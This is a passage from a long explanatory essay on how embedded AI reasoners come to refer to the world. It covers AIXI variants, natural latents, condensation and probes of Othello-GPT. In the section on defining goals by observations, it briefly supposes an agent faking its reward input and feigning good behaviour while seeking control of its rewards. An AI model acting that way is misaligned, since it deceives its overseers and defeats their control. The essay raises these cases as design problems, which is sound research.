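| The universe is a set of objects shaped like experiences | 900 bits | 5 bits | 905 bits |

The complicated bridge takes 25 more bits to describe than the simple one, but the physics that goes with it is 30 bits shorter. The hypothesis with the complicated bridge is therefore 5 bits shorter overall, and the predictor gives it 2⁵ = 32 times as much weight.

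Bensinger's apricot example shows what happens if we penalize hypotheses for complex physics but not for complex bridges. The physical world can then be as simple as you like, because a separate clause in the bridge can connect each atom of the apricot to some complicated experience. The apricot hypothesis would easily win. For the robot, facts about doors and shadows would appear only in the bridge. This also brings back Newman's objection, since with enough arbitrary clauses any collection of atoms can correspond to any series of experiences.

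If hypotheses are penalized only for the complexity of their bridges, the best hypothesis is a world made of objects shaped like the reasoner's own mental states. Its bridge is the very simple rule that whenever the reasoner experiences something, that thing exists. The robot's world would then contain a "high D" object whenever D was high, so D could never be wrong.

Counting the bits in both parts rules out both extremes, which helps an account of reference allow for error and pick out one thing. But a 5-bit advantage is fragile because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages could easily add ten bits to one hypothesis and remove ten from the other. Enough further data would usually outweigh such a difference, but if the two hypotheses made the same predictions forever, the choice between them would depend on the language.

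### Which part of the world is the reasoner

A bridge must specify where Cai is as well as how tiles look, because Cai sees only four of them. In a three-by-three grid without diagonal effects, a corner tile has two neighbours and any other edge tile has three, so the fact that the colours come in fours is evidence that Cai is in the middle. In a 100-by-100 grid, 9,604 tiles have four neighbours, and specifying one of them would take about 13 more bits. Even if a world's laws are short, specifying the reasoner's location in it can take many bits.

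Cai's belief that it is a black tile cannot be the whole truth, because one tile with three possible shades could not carry out Cai's reasoning. Bensinger notes that either Cai's computations happen outside the grid, or the world is much more complicated than Cai thinks. Even a better model could not include every detail of Cai, because it would have to include Cai's model of itself, that model's model of itself, and so on.

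People also had to discover where in the world their thinking takes place. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. Anatomists later examined the brains of other people, found a mesh of connected cells, and concluded that the same sort of organ was doing their own thinking. An embedded reasoner could learn about itself in a similar way, by identifying a kind of machine in its surroundings and then hypothesizing that it is a machine of that kind.

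Demski and Garrabrant note that a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, which may leave the agent unsure which copy it is. Suppose the twin robots in matching buildings each had a map of both buildings. If their inputs were always the same, neither could do better than give each location a probability of one half. Each robot's D would still be about its own door. So a reasoner can be uncertain, or even wrong, about where it is without this changing what its perceptual states are about.

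Bridge hypotheses likewise help a reasoner find out what its states refer to, without making them refer. With a good bridge, the robot's world-model can have separate entries for the door, the light and the sensor, and can explain D's errors. But the bridge is itself an internal state, so its content needs explaining, just as the content of Yudkowsky's "Sun" hypothesis did. Bensinger explains that "Cai believes" means only that Cai makes predictions and chooses actions as though it had the belief. The account therefore needs an interpreter unless something else, such as causation or selection, gives the bridge its content.

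### A predictor that rules out its own existence

Naturalised induction means learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. Soares argues that limiting Solomonoff's method to programs a real machine could run does not achieve this. Suppose the predictor considers only programs that are shorter than some limit and take at most *t* steps per turn. It has to run these programs to make a prediction, so it takes more than *t* steps per turn. A program that computes a world containing the predictor must carry out the predictor's steps along with everything else, so it also takes more than *t* steps per turn. The predictor therefore excludes that program and assigns the world it computes a probability of zero.

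With 1,000 programs and a limit of a million steps each, for example, the predictor may need up to a billion steps per turn, a thousand times as many as it allows any world. Raising the limit also raises the number of steps the predictor takes. No evidence can correct the mistake of assigning a probability of zero, because Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

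The predictor might still predict D's readings almost perfectly using a small program that captures how doors and shadows behave, even though the world is far larger than the program. But it cannot assign any probability to the truth about where the readings come from. Soares concludes that an embedded reasoner has to reason about worlds it cannot compute, which means being uncertain about the results of calculations as well as about facts. He wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

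Solomonoff's theory specifies which environments are possible, how much weight each environment gets, and how to score a predictor in each of them. Soares argues that all three become open questions once the world contains the predictor.

- **Which worlds are possible?** Most programs do not contain the learner, so it would be odd to test the learner on all of them. But nobody has a good definition of what it is for a program to contain, or "embed", an algorithm. The set must also include the real world. Current physics seems to be computable to any desired precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, so a learner should be able to cope with surprises.
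- **What counts as learning well?** Solomonoff's predictor can only watch. An embedded one might build a better sensor, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it should score more for doing so.
- **How much weight should each world get?** The weights should favour simple worlds, but it may be hard to define simplicity for a set of possible realities that could include things other than programs.

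Asking what it means for a world to contain an algorithm is close to asking what it means for one thing to refer to another. A corridor full of air molecules might be said to contain the robot's program under some contrived mapping, just as the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade correspond to India.

Soares also describes a game that the division into agent and environment cannot capture. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or attempt a very long calculation that would let it open the box and take them all. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions. An agent that had stored the answer in memory would send the same action as one that calculated it, so the environment would have to respond to both in the same way, even though only the second would overheat.

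### The anvil problem

If a real computer ran something like AIXI, it might drop an anvil on itself to see what would happen. Researchers call this the anvil problem. In every hypothesis AIXI considers, the computer is part of the environment at the other end of its input and output channel, and AIXI would keep choosing actions even if the computer were destroyed.

Hutter does not think AIXI would do this. He has replied that dualism does not stop humans from avoiding harm, since for much of history people believed in an immaterial soul and mostly managed fine. A critic can answer that those people also felt pain, and that people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. But engineers could give AIXI a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever its hardware was at risk, and AIXI would learn to avoid whatever came before the signal without knowing what the signal meant.

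Cole Wyeth developed a variant of AIXI that might learn about the danger from experience. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with its circuits, so that it moves left when it had calculated that it should move right. The usual extension of AIXI to such cases treats the move as if someone else had briefly chosen its action, which is no evidence about how the environment works. Wyeth's variant recalculates what it would have chosen and treats the difference as an effect of the environment on its action. It can then learn which physical events disrupt its actions, and infer that a falling anvil would disrupt them permanently. Wyeth's argument that it would avoid the anvil is informal and assumes that engineers could build a very good approximation to AIXI.

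Even this variant cannot represent its choices as depending on the computer. It would protect the computer much as someone who believes in a soul looks after their body. Hutter may well be right about how such an agent would behave, but an agent can avoid the anvil without any state that represents the computer as doing its thinking.

### What happens when one program must explain everything

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it explain its actions and inputs by the same rules. Wyeth (2025) reported that he could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, although many people had assumed that this approach would not work. In May 2025, Wyeth and Hutter examined the question in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by studying joint AIXI, a variant that predicts the entire history of actions and inputs as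 a single sequence.

Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so none of those hypotheses correctly describes its own behaviour. This makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions, so Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns what may be the simplest possible environment, in which each input repeats the action before it. A person would notice this rule within a few turns. They proved that for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the total probability it gives to the inputs, given the actions, falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail in this way because one of its hypotheses is a program that repeats whatever action it receives, and the probability it gives to the inputs can never fall below that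 program's starting weight.

Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, whereas joint AIXI also judges its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the actions well, even if it is wrong about the inputs.

The positive result depends on a small change to the predictor, which is to rescale its probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Solomonoff's weights leave some probability unassigned because programs can stop writing. If the predictor gives 30% to a 0 and 60% to a 1, for example, rescaling makes these 33% and 67%. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this change the joint predictor can learn any deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever actions the adversary chooses. As long as the interaction never ends, the probability it gives to the correct next input tends to 1. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments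 that involve chance, though this remains an open problem.

Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, so it might never choose the sequences that cause trouble. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. In any case, these theorems are about prediction. An agent could learn the repeating rule perfectly whether it was connected to a mirror or to a loop of wire, so its success would not show which of these its states were about.

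### Reflective oracles

Another way to deal with joint AIXI's problem is to expand the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain agents like AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in 2015 with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output a 1, even when that program consults the same oracle.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output will more likely than not be a 1, and then outputs a 1 only if the answer is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. So the oracle answers at random, with "yes" half the time. The program then outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the rules allow either answer.

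With such an oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses can now include its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter say this neatly resolves the problems in their paper. They also note that a program can approximate some reflective oracles, getting closer to the right answers the longer it runs. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not remove Soares's difficulty for a machine smaller than its world.

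The oracle lets a reasoner consider worlds that contain an agent exactly like itself, which is a step towards self-reference. But the theorist still specifies the channel through which the reasoner receives its inputs. If a hypothesis contains several such agents, the oracle does not determine which of them is the reasoner.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that it requires us to supply a probability distribution that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it leaves open how an embedded reasoner should arrive at one.

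### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal theory of naturalized induction* (2021) uses hypotheses that cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. A hypothesis can use a set of probability distributions where the reasoner has no good grounds for choosing one. Each hypothesis determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. A reasoner then looks for itself wherever the world runs the reasoner's program, so it needs no separate bridge between its experience and the world.

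Of these repairs, this one comes closest to explaining self-reference, because it offers an answer to Soares's question of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The answer depends on how physical states vary with computations, so it does not require an interpreter. But the fact that the corridor contains a machine running the robot's program does not determine what any state of that program is about, since the twin robots run the same program and their D registers are about different doors.

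Critics have mainly objected to what the theory implies about preferences. It requires that an agent never count the world's running more programs as a loss, so the agent could not prefer that a miserable mind had never existed. Kosoy acknowledged that this is counterintuitive. It is a serious drawback in a general theory of rational agents, though it does not refute the account of what the world is running.

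### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to the idea of predicting actions and inputs together. They call each hypothesis a "universe" and write it λ. A universe gives a probability to every possible history of actions and inputs. The agent updates its beliefs when it acts as well as when it observes something. If *h* is the history so far, its weight for λ after it takes the action *a* is

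*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*),

where ρ(*a* | *h*) is the average probability that its hypotheses gave to that action.

Suppose two robots with the same software reach similar junctions, and each must go or wait. One robot considers two universes equally likely. In the first, the software makes each robot go 90% of the time, and in the second only 10% of the time. Before acting, it gives the other robot a 50% chance of going. If it then goes, its weight for the first universe rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the other robot's chance of going rises to

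0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence, so its estimate would stay at 50%. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff-style weights always create some links of this kind between agent and environment, because a universe has a shorter description when the two share part of their code.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent gives any weight to the true universe, its predictions of what actually happens converge to the true probabilities. To meet this condition, they use either a reflective oracle or a new construction of theirs, a predictor whose hypotheses contain programs that can consult it. The guarantee does not cover predictions of what would happen if the agent acted differently. An agent might believe that departing from its habits would show that it lives in a terrible universe, so it would never depart from them and never find out that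 it was mistaken.

The framework improves prediction in a way that matters when agents resemble one another, but it does much less to explain how an agent's internal states refer to the world. The agent's model of itself predicts which actions come next, and it need not represent a computer, a location or any physical object that could be damaged. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the environment changes the agent's policy or the agent changes its own.

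The framework also removes the distinction Cai depended on. Programs count as the same universe if they give the same probabilities to every history. Suppose one program describes a corridor with a door, and another describes a machine that feeds the robot exactly the inputs it would have received from the corridor, whatever the robot did. In this framework these are a single hypothesis, with no separate physics and bridge to weigh against each other. A defender could reply that any actual machine would have to store a particular program, whose parts might represent a door. That may be so, but the predictions would be the same either way, so the parts would represent a door because of the program's structure and how the machine came to use it.

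## Keeping reference fixed when the world-model changes

A reasoner usually states its goals in terms of the parts of its world-model. A new model may predict equally well or better but have different parts, so to keep its goals, the reasoner has to find the old parts in the new model. Soares calls this task "ontology identification."

His example is a goal that seems easy to state: make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a definite atomic structure, so we can score an agent by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and adding up the counts over time. To apply this score, we have to find the carbon atoms in a model of the world. Suppose the model is a program the agent found by searching for programs that predict its inputs. The program's memory is full of changing 0s and 1s, none of them labeled "carbon".

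Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be complicated and have awkward cases. Atoms are not basic objects in a quantum-mechanical model, and there may be no exact moment during the breaking of a bond, for example, when the count should drop. The delivery robot has a milder version of this problem when hinge angles replace "open" and "shut" in its model.

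### Why not define the goal by observations?

An agent's inputs can stay the same kind of thing when its world-model changes, so a designer might try to define its goal in terms of them. AIXI avoids ontology identification this way, by maximising a reward received through its input channel.

Soares objects that we care about what happens in the world, not what the agent observes. If an agent is rewarded only when its video feed shows smiling human faces, a capable agent could keep a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Similarly, if the robot's goal were to keep D high, taping dark card over the lens would satisfy it.

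Having people hand out the rewards and punish tampering doesn't help much either. The agent might behave well as long as people controlled the rewards, while looking for a way to take control itself. Better sensors make an input harder to fake, but the agent will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. Designers are bad at guessing what the easiest way will be. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design a circuit that oscillated. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

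### Translating old states into new ones

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a goal from one model to another. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state determines what the agent senses. The available actions and sensations are the same in both models.

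The method looks for a function φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with different probabilities. If *U* is the value that the goal gave to each old state *o*, the value of a new state *s* is

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum covers all the old states. The method also needs a function ψ that goes from old states to new ones. A computer adjusts φ and ψ together until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. To test this, it translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The reverse trip should work too, and matching states should produce the same sensations.

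In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for a translation ten times from random starting points, and the best one was roughly as follows.

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Value |
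|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. For example, to predict what happens when it moves right from new square 4, we translate new square 4 to old square 3, move right to old square 4, and translate back to new square 5, which is correct.

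The translation is worse in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, which is true of most squares, but his figures imply that new square 3 maps back to itself only 28% of the time. If the old goal had been to stand on old square 2, the translation would give new square 3 a value of about 0.5, but it is not clear that standing there would half satisfy the goal.

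De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors change. Because it relies on structure, it also has some of the same problems as structural resemblance. If two rooms led to the same sensations and responded to actions in the same way, the search could match either room in the old model with either room in the new one. The search also always returns the best translation it finds, even when the old model described something that does not exist, such as phlogiston. A very poor fit might be a sign that nothing in the old model has a counterpart in the new one, but the method includes no rule for how poor the fit would have to be.

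### The pointers problem

John Wentworth stated the difficulty more generally in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables that they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

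Some latent variables in a reasoner's model may match nothing in the world. For example, if a person wants ghosts to be happy, believing that they are happy isn't enough to fulfill that want, but there are no ghosts to make happy. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, each latent variable in a model stands for in the world, and to explain why it stands for that thing. Wentworth posed the problem for a textbook agent that stands outside its environment, so it doesn't arise from embeddedness, though embedded reasoners have it too.

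An AI system that tries to learn what someone wants can go wrong if it ignores this problem. Suppose it shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. Some of these worlds contain a massacre that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks them highly, but they rank a world lower when its pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the system's possible actions instead would help only if they could predict what those actions would do. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, might have no way to represent genetic engineering, let alone predict its effects.

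The system could use the person's model or its own, and both cause trouble. The person's model may be wrong about the world, in which case the system will predict badly. The system's own model may predict well but have no variable for what the person cares about. Wentworth thought that some variables must have counterparts in both models. A tree, for example, is a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps predict what others will be like.

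### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proposed a test for which latent variables have such counterparts. Divide the evidence into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** The parts are independent once you know Λ, so that P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) × P(*x*₂ | λ).
2. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to reveal Λ. If H(Λ | *X*) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once you know *X*, then H(Λ | *X*₁) = H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

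The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it accurately in any reasonably large region, and once you know it, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a distant one.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. If the first batch has 712 heads, you should expect about 71% heads in the second. But if you already knew that the bias was exactly 0.7, you would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

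It meets the redundancy condition approximately. If the bias is *p*, an estimate from one batch has a typical error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000),

which is largest for a fair coin, where it is about 0.016. Each batch therefore fixes the bias to within about 0.016, and the two estimates will nearly agree. Single flips would not be enough. One head raises your estimate of the bias from 1/2 to only 2/3, so the bias is far from natural if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are one flip each. Whether a latent variable is natural depends on how we divide up the evidence.

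No finite batch reveals the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell do their calculation for a simpler quantity, whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. You can usually tell this from the second batch, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

Their first theorem is that if one variable mediates between the parts, and either part reveals a second variable, then the first variable determines the second. Whatever the two parts share has to pass through the mediator, and the second variable is something they share. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about the second variable is at most

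ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy).

The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the parts once you know the mediator. The redundancy error is the most uncertainty that can remain about the second variable when you know only one of the parts. In the example, knowing the bias should therefore leave at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

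### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same evidence. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents divide the evidence into the same two parts and give the same probability to every combination of the parts' values. They also assume that each agent has a latent variable that mediates between the parts. Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

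The "if" follows from the first theorem. For the "only if", Bob could use the first part of the evidence, *X*₁, as his latent variable. It mediates between the parts because once you know *X*₁, there is nothing more to learn about it from *X*₂. He could also use the second part. So if every variable Bob might use determines Alice's, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each determines the other.

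This helps with the hinge. Suppose the robot has two rangefinders, unaffected by shadows, pointing at the top and bottom of the doorway. Either reading alone shows whether the door is open. In the new model, the hinge angle accounts for everything the two readings have in common. The angle must therefore determine whether the door is open, so the robot can restate its old goals in terms of angles. It cannot work out the angle from knowing only that the door is open, because a door can be open at many angles.

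The result is much weaker for register D. Suppose the evidence has two parts, D and whether the robot gets through the doorway, and the robot gets through exactly when the door is open. With the earlier figures, there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the door, and D removes only half of that. Another agent could make the same predictions using the reading of D as its latent variable, which would leave the other 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the door. So this evidence doesn't guarantee that "the door is open" will carry over to a new model. For that, the robot would need more reliable sensors or many more readings.

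You can tell what kind of crystal a diamond is from any small piece of it, and once you know that, the vibrations in distant pieces are roughly independent. So the kind of crystal is plausibly a natural latent, and a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the pieces and explains what they have in common should contain it in some form. But the goal was to maximise the quantity of diamond, and you can't tell from a small piece how many atoms are in the whole stone. The agent would still have to find every region of diamond and decide what to count at the edges.

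Two variables can also match in information without matching in reference. Suppose someone hears creaks and feels chills at night, and explains both by a ghost. A friend discovers that both come from a draught. If each creak and each chill was enough to reveal the "ghost", the theorem implies that the friend's variable for the draught determines the first person's variable for the ghost. Yet someone who wanted the ghost to be happy would not want anything for the draught. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that being happy was part of the concept of the ghost, and that nothing in the evidence of creaks and chills matches that part. This seems right, but then something other than the theorem has to determine whether enough of a concept has survived for it to still refer to anything.

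### Attaching words to shared clusters

In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell used natural latents to explain how people can learn words so quickly. Children often learn a new word from a few examples, and sometimes from one. This would be impossible if a word could mean anything. Even 20 black or white pixels can form 2²⁰ (just over a million) pictures, and a word might apply to any set of them. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining possible meanings, so a child would need more than a million examples to learn one word. Children must therefore have divided the world into a fairly small number of candidate meanings before they hear the word.

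In the toy model, Alice and Bob each sort the same kind of unlabeled data into clusters. They must assign the same probabilities to new data. Within each cluster, an item's features must be independent of one another, and an item's cluster must be identifiable even when any one feature is ignored. An item's cluster is then approximately a natural latent, so Alice's clusters match Bob's. If someone points to an item and says a word, Alice and Bob can each attach the word to that item's cluster. About one example per word is therefore enough for them to mostly agree about which new items it applies to.

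Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a well-known dataset with four measurements for each of about 150 irises. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, calling the runs "Alice" and "Bob". Each run's labels had about 1.57 bits of uncertainty, close to what three clusters of equal size would give. Knowing Bob's label for a flower left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Their theory predicted at most 0.37 bits, but that bound left out any difference between the runs' predictions for new flowers. They did not know how to account for such a difference. The omission matters because people usually adopt a new model when it predicts better than the old one.

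The two runs did agree, but this is not surprising, since both used the same program and the same four features. Minds that differed more might not pick out the same features. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged this gap and suggested that agents might at least share a sense of which things are near one another in space and time.

They also sketched how to extend this to words like "teacup". A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so you can tell its shape from the positions of its particles at any one time. If the cup moves around enough, its current state tells you nothing about its state much later except its shape. The shape is therefore roughly a natural latent over different times. Once you know the shape, you can infer every particle's path from the path of any one particle, so the cup's path through space is roughly a natural latent over its particles. Nouns for rigid objects might then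 refer to clusters of similar shapes, and verbs to clusters of similar paths, such as free fall. The sketch does not specify which features of a shape matter, and with two cups in a room it would combine their shapes into a single variable.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has a similar aim but covers many concepts at once. *Condensation* (2025), a review by Demski, compares the theory's goals and methods to those of natural latents. In condensation, each latent variable has a list of the observations it helps explain, and it must be possible to rebuild every observation from the variables that list it. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, likens these lists to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find which books to fetch.

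Suppose three robots send daily reports. Robots 1 and 2 are in the same building and robot 3 is in another. Every report includes whether it is sunny and whether that robot's battery is full, and robots 1 and 2 also report whether the lights are on in their building. These are five separate facts, each as likely to be true as false, so there are five bits altogether. We could keep each fact in its own file or put all five in one.

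| Question about | Information in the reports | Fetched from separate files | Fetched from one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Robot 3 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Robots 1 and 2 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| All three robots | 5 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |

Both systems store five bits, so they compress equally well. Separate files are better at condensation because nobody has to fetch anything irrelevant to a question. Eisenstat's theory scores a set of latent variables by comparing these quantities for every possible group of observations. According to *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), the main claim is that there is roughly a right answer to which concepts are in some data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them.

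The agreement does not always extend to individual concepts, which matters for reference. Suppose a second agent replaces the file "the lights are on" with a file "the lights match the weather", which is true when it is sunny and the lights are on or when it is cloudy and the lights are off. Anyone who asks about robot 1 fetches the weather file anyway, and can work out from the two files whether the lights are on. The replacement doesn't change how many bits the agent fetches for any question, so its score is also perfect. Eisenstat's theorem allows for this because, for perfect scores, it guarantees a match between the agents only when we combine each latent variable with the more widely shared ones. Here it guarantees a match for the pair of files, but not for the lights file alone. Something other than the score must make "the lights are on" a better concept than its replacement, just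 as something had to make "open" better than "quopen".

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) lists further limits. In one example, there are many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice. If each die appears in enough sums, two agents can agree about its bias. Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones. In a random walk, where a number goes up or down by one at each step, two reasonable sets of latent variables need not match one to one. Each variable in one set may instead depend on a few in the other. It is also unclear how the theory applies to a scene with structure at many similar scales, such as a tree and its branches.

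### Concepts that may not be natural

We can easily define a concept that meets neither condition for being a natural latent. In the coin example, one such concept is whether the first flips of the two batches match. Neither batch alone reveals this, and knowing it leaves the batches almost as closely related as before. Nobody needs this concept, but some of the concepts people care about most may have the same problem.

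*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents keeps reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely considers friendship, loyalty or beauty. It proposes monogamy and consciousness as test cases. If the two parts of the evidence are what a couple did in March and what they did in June, either month might look much the same whether or not they were monogamous. Someone who knew they were monogamous could also still learn plenty about June from March, such as where the couple lived. A defender could set aside facts like their address and ask whether monogamy explains what else the months have in common. But this doesn't help with the other condition, that each month alone be enough to tell whether the couple were monogamous.

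One reader of the post suggested that chairs might not form a natural category either, since rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats are united by the fact that one person can sit on them. If so, an agent that never sits down might have no use for the concept. Another reader asked whether honesty would make sense to an agent far more capable than people. Someone who sets a trap for ants deceives them, but we would hardly call that dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants.

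Others may still have a concept even if it is not natural. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns what Alice can be sure of when all she assumes about Bob's latent variable is that it mediates. People translate "monogamy" between languages well enough, probably because they have similar lives and interests. An AI system might learn the concept from people too, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

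Demski points out that natural latents and condensation both assume that two agents already agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. This assumption matters a lot for the twin robots in matching buildings. Their camera readings have the same probability distribution, so any natural latent in one robot's model has an exact counterpart in the other's, even though the two latents concern different doors. To tell them apart, we have to specify that the readings come from different cameras. The mathematics does not determine which camera a reading comes from, because that depends on which corridor's light reached the sensor.

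## What the internal states of trained networks track

Researchers can read, copy and change every number inside an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. They can therefore check what a network's internal states carry information about and whether the network uses that information.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. Training adjusts a transformer to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or some other symbol) in a sequence. Each layer turns the sequence so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer.

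### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations on many inputs, label each input with some fact, and train a small classifier to recover the fact from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about that fact. In an intervention, researchers change the activations partway through a calculation and check whether the output changes as it should if the fact were different.

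A successful probe proves little by itself. Activations depend on the input, so a powerful enough probe may be able to compute from them almost anything that follows from the input. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a network that receives the moves of a board game and only stores them. If the probe learned the rules during its own training, it could report the position of every piece, even though the network never computed them. Similarly, a probe on the robot's camera sensor could learn to report open doors, but that wouldn't mean the charges on the sensor are about doors.

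A weak probe is less likely to work out the property itself instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe, for example, can only take weighted sums of the activations. Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. But a trained network could still compute the property without using it, and only an intervention tests whether the network uses it.

### A network trained on Othello

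In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It received no rules or picture of the board, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were next to each other.

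After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, whereas the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong 26% of the time.

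Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, it averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. The later layers therefore can't have been responding only to a stored list of moves.

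Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why linear probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, and not whether it is black or white. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then the colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

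colour = *m* × *t*,

and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. An intervention that simply added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations left 0.10 mistakes per case.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colour from the ownership and vice versa. So the amount of information doesn't determine which of them the state is about, just as the score in condensation gave no reason to prefer "the lights are on" to "the lights match the weather". Other parts of the network give a reason to choose ownership, because some of the components that move information along the sequence attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

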